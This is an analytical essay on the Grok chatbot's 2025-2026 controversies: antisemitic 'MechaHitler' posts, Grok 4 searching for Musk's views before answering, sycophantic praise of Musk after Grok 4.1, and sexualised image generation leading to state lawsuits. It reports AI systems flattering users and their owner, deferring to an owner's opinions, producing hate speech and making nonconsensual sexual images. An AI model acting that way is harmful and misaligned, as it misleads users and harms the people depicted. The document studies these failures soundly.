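The private version of Grok is evidence against retraining as the main cause, because if xAI had damaged the model itself, the app should have gone wrong too, unless it was running a different version. Mahadevan and Mowshowitz may also disagree less than they seem to, since a short instruction can drastically change a model's behavior if post-training has only weakly trained it to refuse, and change it very little if that training was strong.

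Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, stressed the role of training data. He told NPR that language models don't precisely understand their prompts and first learn from unfiltered text off the internet. He thought live internet access added to the risk, as it had with Tay. 80,000 Hours suggests that Grok may have been caught in a feedback loop on 8 July, because screenshots of its worst replies spread fastest and it searched X while writing new replies, so it kept finding evidence that it was the sort of chatbot that praises Hitler.

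Nobody outside xAI can confirm this for @grok, but something very similar happened to Grok 4 within days. When asked for its surname, Grok 4 had none, so it searched the web, found the meme and answered "MechaHitler". On 15 July, xAI changed the prompt to stop this. Willison (2025) highlights a new line instructing Grok to rely on its own analysis rather than on what earlier versions had said.

The Washington Post's *X ordered its Grok chatbot to ‘tell like it is.’* (2025) reports that Persily thought much depended on whether users had tricked Grok or its instructions had been biased all along. He was less interested in a trick unless it revealed how the model normally behaves. By that standard, the Steinberg reply is the more telling case, because Grok produced it without being tricked.

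### The reaction

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), which campaigns against antisemitism, called the posts "irresponsible, dangerous and antisemitic". In January it had defended Musk, calling what many people thought was a Nazi salute an "awkward gesture". After Grok's posts, it said its brief tests showed the chatbot reproducing extremists' vocabulary, and it urged AI companies to employ experts in coded hate speech. OECD's *ADL Finds xAI's Grok Chatbot Fails to Detect and Counters Antisemitism* (2026) reports that six months later, Grok came last of six leading models in the ADL's index at detecting and countering antisemitic and extremist content. A stray set of instructions would not explain such a broad weakness.

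Turkey blocked some access to Grok, and Poland said it would report xAI to the European Commission. Linda Yaccarino resigned as chief executive of X on 9 July. Grok had written sexual comments about her the day before, but there is no direct evidence that this was why she left.

On 21 July, a bipartisan group of 14 senators and two House members wrote to Musk. They asked what tests xAI had run before its updates, whether those tests had shown any warning signs, and what had happened to the checks promised in May. They also asked whether xAI planned versions of Grok in which antisemitic remarks would count as "a feature rather than a bug". They focused on the 4 July update and did not mention the code change that xAI had blamed nine days earlier.

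xAI also appears to have lost a government deal, for a time, because of the scandal. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys technology for federal agencies, was close to an agreement with xAI when the posts appeared. The Independent's *Trump officials wanted to give Musk’s xAI a huge contract* summarises Wired's reporting, based on emails, on how the deal fell through. FedScoop notes that two of Wired's sources believed Grok's antisemitism was the reason, while the GSA replied that a model's absence from its list should not be read as exclusion. The Pentagon announced its own contract with xAI on 14 July, six days after the Hitler posts.

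An official told FedScoop that the GSA's safety team later examined Grok 3 and Grok 4 and tried to reproduce the problem. In September the agency signed an agreement after all. It offered Grok to agencies for 42 cents and lasted 18 months, longer than the agreements with the other AI companies, Fortune (2025) reported.

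## What did Klee's later stories show about Musk's influence?

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, the day after the Hitler posts. Within two days users noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. They could watch this happen, because Grok 4 shows a log of its reasoning and searches while it works on an answer.

Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher, heard about it on 11 July and paid $22.50 for a month's access to check. He asked Grok for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the Israel-Palestine conflict. In the log he published in *Grok* (2025), Grok wrote that it had no personal opinions, then searched the web for Musk's stance, which "could provide context, given his influence". It also searched X for posts by Musk that mentioned Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas. The searches returned 10 web pages and 19 posts, and Grok answered "Israel".

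To check for a hidden instruction, Willison asked Grok for its system prompt and the instructions for its search tool. Neither mentioned Musk. A chatbot can misquote its prompt, but this one also allowed Grok to reveal its instructions to anyone who asked, which would be a strange line to include if xAI was hiding something there. Willison guessed that Grok often searched for Musk's opinion when asked for its own because it could identify xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner. He thought there was a good chance that nobody had intended this.

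The result depended on the wording and on chance. When Willison changed "Who do you support" to "Who should one support", Grok ran five searches and wrote a long answer with a table of arguments for each side. Another user saw Grok search for its own earlier statements instead of Musk's, then answer "Palestine". The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) lists abortion, the First Amendment and immigration among the other subjects that led Grok to search for Musk's views. Grok did not do this when asked about the best type of mango.

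xAI's explanation was much the same as Willison's. On 13 July, a note in Grok's prompt conceded that taking preferences from its developers' public statements was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI", and promised a fix to the model itself. Two days later the company explained that Grok, when asked what it thought, would reason that an AI has no opinions and then look for what xAI or Musk had said, so as to align itself with the company. The line that xAI added to the prompt that day, telling Grok to rely on its own analysis, also ruled out the stated beliefs of Musk and xAI.

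This account suits xAI because it makes nobody responsible, but Willison had reached it first, using evidence that any subscriber could check. If it is right, an owner can influence a chatbot's answers without giving an order. Musk posts about politics on the network that Grok searches, and Grok had somehow come to use his views as a guide. The prompt may have made this worse by telling Grok to assume that media viewpoints are biased, which would have given Musk's posts more weight.

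### Musk against LeBron James

Klee's story of 21 November, four months later, was about Grok's deference to Musk. Two days earlier, an X user had asked Grok whether LeBron James or Elon Musk was fitter. Grok's answer, quoted in Gizmodo's *Grok Says Elon Musk Is Smarter Than Einstein*, was that James "dominates in raw athleticism" but Musk has the edge in "holistic fitness" because he works 80 to 100 hours a week at his companies. When the user told it to really choose, the answer was Musk. Klee's headline says Grok called Musk "more athletic" than James, which is a slightly inaccurate description of this answer because it rated James higher on athleticism.

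Other users then tried their own comparisons. eWeek's *Elon Musk Tops Every Grok Matchup, No Matter the Prompt* (2025) credits the Rolling Stone story with one of the best examples. A user asked Grok whether an American football team should have drafted Peyton Manning, Ryan Leaf or Musk in 1998. Manning became one of the great quarterbacks, while Leaf failed. Grok picked Musk "without hesitation" and said he would "redefine quarterbacking". Grok also ranked his intelligence among the top ten minds in history.

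Many of Grok's answers start with the plain fact, then switch to a comparison that Musk can win. In one, Mike Tyson would overwhelm Musk in a straight fight, but Musk might "hack the rules or deploy gadgets". In another, Einstein transformed physics, but Musk has a broader, more applied intelligence.

According to eWeek, Rolling Stone described users baiting Grok with increasingly absurd prompts and Grok declaring Musk the best every time. That account makes the users partly responsible, but Musk blamed them entirely, writing that "adversarial prompting" had led Grok into "saying absurdly positive things about me". He added a crude insult about his own weight. Many of Grok's posts disappeared from X. Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* reports that xAI responded to its questions about the deletions only with "Legacy Media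 Lies".

### An instruction, an update or leading questions?

Adversarial prompting means wording a request so that an AI system gives an answer its makers tried to prevent. Some users were certainly trying to get a ridiculous answer, such as the one who asked whether Musk would make a better communist than Stalin. But the question about LeBron James contains no trick, and The Daily Beast points out that many of the prompts were open-ended. One user, without mentioning Musk, asked Grok to name the greatest person in modern history, and Grok named Musk. That answer is weaker evidence than it looks, because X was by then full of screenshots of Grok praising him, which Grok may have retrieved.

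Users also ran some rough experiments. One had been arguing with Musk about the fall of Rome, which Musk blames on population decline. Grok agreed with this theory when the user presented it as Musk's opinion, but rejected it when he presented it as Bill Gates's. In another test, from Cracked's *The Most Entertaining Moments from Grok's Praise of Elon Musk on X*, someone showed Grok two pictures and asked which best portrayed the ideal masculine form. Grok chose Michelangelo's *David*, but switched to the man on the left when the user asked again and mentioned that this was Elon Musk.

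Each comparison uses a single pair of answers, so chance may explain some of the difference. But VentureBeat reports that Grok was often far more critical when users replaced Musk's name with Gates's or someone else's. If clever wording alone explained the praise for Musk, it should have drawn similar praise for Gates. A stronger test would be to ask ChatGPT and Gemini the same questions, to see whether chatbots in general flatter whichever famous person a user mentions.

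404 Media's *Elon Musk Could 'Drink Piss Better Than Any Human in History'* suggested that xAI may have ordered the praise, saying Grok had "seemingly been reprogrammed to treat Musk like a god". The "seemingly" marks this as an inference from Grok's answers. The February instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk of spreading misinformation was a precedent, and the South African episode had shown how far Grok could overapply an instruction. But nobody has produced an instruction to praise Musk, and one that made him a laughing stock would have served him poorly.

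The third possibility is that the model had changed. xAI announced Grok 4.1 on 17 November, two days before the LeBron James question. The company says it used reinforcement learning, which rewards some answers over others, to improve the model's style and personality, and that other AI models judged the answers. This kind of training can make a chatbot more pleasant to talk to, but also more likely to flatter.

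xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), the company's own safety report, has numbers on this. The test asks a factual question and adds a wrong hint, for instance asking for the missing element in sodium bicarbonate and suggesting nitrogen. Grok 4 went along with the hint 7% of the time. Grok 4.1 did so 19% of the time when it reasoned first and 23% when it answered directly. The card says that training the model to be less sycophantic worked, but by its own table the new model was about three times as sycophantic as the old one.

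But a model that was merely eager to agree with users should have accepted the Roman theory from Gates as well, so something specific to Musk must have contributed. The most likely cause is the tendency xAI had described in July, when Grok looked to Musk for its opinions, combined with a more flattering model and users who enjoyed provoking it. This is still an inference. xAI had been testing early versions of 4.1 on live traffic since 1 November, but the praise went viral only on the 19th, perhaps because nobody had asked the right question before or because something else changed that week.

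Particle.news' *Grok's Founder‑Flattering Answers Lead to Deletions and System‑Prompt Change* reports that xAI then edited the prompt to limit Grok's use of older posts by Musk and xAI. Particle.news publishes machine-written summaries, so the claim needs confirmation from a better source. If the report is correct, it suggests that xAI also suspected the July problem had come back. According to the model card for Grok 4.20, a later version, xAI was using a language model by April 2026 to detect and penalise sycophancy during training (xAI, 2026).

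### The companion and the contract

It is easier to see who is responsible for a product than for one of Grok's answers, because a company has to decide to launch a product. Klee's story of 14 July reported two such decisions. Paying subscribers could switch on a "companion", either a cartoon red panda or a scantily clad anime girl, with a brooding anime boy to follow, and xAI had won its Pentagon contract. Cyber Daily's *Grok gets NSFW companion and a US$200m Pentagon contract* (2025) covered both a day later.

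On 12 July, xAI apologised for Grok's praise of Hitler. Two days later it was selling erotic companions to consumers and AI to the armed forces, though the companions and the military contract had little to do with each other. In a speech printed in the Congressional Record's *Department of Defense and Grok AI* (2025), a senator called the contract "dangerous" and demanded that the Trump administration explain it. He was worried about MechaHitler, and the passage on Grok opens with the Nazi posts rather than the companions.

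In August Musk himself advertised the sexual side of Grok. xAI had added an image and video generator, Grok Imagine, and Gizmodo (2025) reviewed his posts promoting it from 2 August onwards. The pictures were overwhelmingly of sexualised women, such as lingerie models, warriors in very little armour and dominatrices. Rolling Stone covered this too, but that story is not among the four with Klee's confirmed byline. The posts are among the best evidence on the question of control, because Musk chose the pictures and posted them from his own account, so nobody has to guess about a prompt or a training run.

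### From "spicy mode" to the courts

Grok Imagine included a "spicy mode" for adult content. In late December 2025, according to Fortune (2026), the @grok account began granting large numbers of requests to alter photographs other people had posted. Users had it undress women or put them in transparent bikinis, and the results appeared publicly in the thread. The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images in nine days and conservatively estimated that 1.8 million were sexualised images of women. Some requests were for pictures of children.

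Some reporting suggests that Musk wanted looser rules for Grok. An opinion piece in The Nation (2026) repeats reports that he had pushed staff to make Grok more risqué. In a story listed by the headline site Techmeme, CNN's Hadas Gold cited a source who described him as frustrated by the limits on the image generator a few weeks before the scandal. This account comes from only one unnamed person, but it fits what Musk had been posting in August.

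Grok's military work grew during the outcry, repeating on a larger scale the pairing Klee had made in July. On 12 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced at SpaceX that Grok would operate inside the Pentagon's network alongside Google's AI, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon is embracing Musk's Grok AI chatbot as it draws global outcry* (2026). Four days later, California's attorney general sent xAI a letter ordering it to stop the creation of nonconsensual sexual images, as described in his office's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026).

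Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies on 23 November 2026. Virginia argues in its complaint that for them weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature", because they drew users to a product that was behind its rivals. xAI, by then called SpaceX Super Intelligence, replied that it had promptly tightened its protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. Both statements are in Rankin (2026), *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, an Associated Press report.

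New Mexico went further on 1 December and sued Musk personally as well as his companies, Willis (2026) reports in *New Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok images of children*. In its 83-page complaint, the state alleges that Grok made sexual images of real children in New Mexico. Faisal (2026) reports in *New Mexico Sues Elon Musk and xAI Over Grok Images of Children* that the state also alleges that employees, testers and users repeatedly warned xAI and Musk that Grok was prone to making such images, and that management dismissed or ignored the warnings.

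These are allegations in a new case. A warning that reached Musk before the launch would be far more damaging than one that arrived during the scandal, but Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok* (2026) notes that the state's press release does not date the warnings. If the case goes ahead, it could bring out internal messages about who decided what, evidence that is missing from nearly every earlier episode.

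### What Klee argues and what others argue

The headlines of Klee's stories don't amount to a case against Musk's control of Grok. Three of the four contain Musk's name, but "Musk's Grok Chatbot" indicates only ownership, and the headline about LeBron James mentions only whom Grok praised. None states that Musk ordered anything. If anything, they present Grok as the culprit, since Grok is the one that "goes full Nazi", "fantasized" and "claims". The wording may not be Klee's, because editors often write headlines.

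Klee comes closest to a causal claim in the MechaHitler story, which, according to Newser's summary, connects the posts to the update that Musk had just announced. That argument is based on timing and concerns only one episode. The story about the companion and the contract makes its point by putting two facts together. A reader may conclude that the Pentagon had picked an unserious supplier, or that Musk would sell anything to anyone, but the headline states neither conclusion. Newser's and eWeek's summaries of Klee's work report quotations and events, and attribute to him no general theory about owners and their chatbots.

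Other writers do have such a theory. In Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon’s Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025), published the same day as Klee's companion story, Mike Masnick argues that X now exists to serve Musk's politics through its ranking of posts, its moderation and a chatbot that checks his posts before answering. Masnick calls Grok "artificial ideology with a very human puppet master" and describes its searches for Musk's posts as deliberate deception, partly because the security researcher Marcus Hutchins had seen Grok try to hide one.

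Masnick's broader worry is reasonable, but Grok's searches for Musk's views don't support his picture of Musk as a puppet master. Willison, whose discovery Masnick relies on, found no instruction in the prompt to search for Musk's views and thought the behavior was probably an accident. The searches were also visible to anyone who opened the log. Gizmodo bluntly describes Musk's fixes as an effort to make Grok agree with him. Musk's complaints about Grok's sources make that a fair reading of his aims, but whether he succeeded is a separate question.

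### Answers Musk did not want

Grok has often disagreed with Musk. In January 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Grok had said Musk was not a good person and had given a long list of complaints to support this, before conceding that some people might see him as a visionary. Grok gave this answer before most of the changes to its prompt, so it mainly shows how Grok behaved early on.

An exchange from mid-July is harder to reconcile with tight control. xAI had rewritten the prompt several times that week and released a new model. At the end of the week, a user complained to Musk that the latest Grok still believed that human activity drives climate change, that the police officer Derek Chauvin killed George Floyd, and that right-wing extremists commit more political violence than left-wing ones. Musk had already objected to the last claim in June.

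Musk posted a facepalm instead of telling the user that Grok was right. He explained, in much cruder words, that when he tried to make Grok less left-wing, it turned too easily into MechaHitler. Masnick rightly treats this as an admission that Musk was manipulating Grok. Musk was also admitting that he couldn't get the result he wanted, even with the whole company at his disposal.

The November praise also had exceptions. EssentiallySports found a user who asked Grok whether to send Kyle Schwarber, Shohei Ohtani or Elon Musk to bat with a baseball game at stake. Grok answered, "Shohei Ohtani, hands down". xAI may have already intervened by then, since the site presents the answer as the end of the craze.
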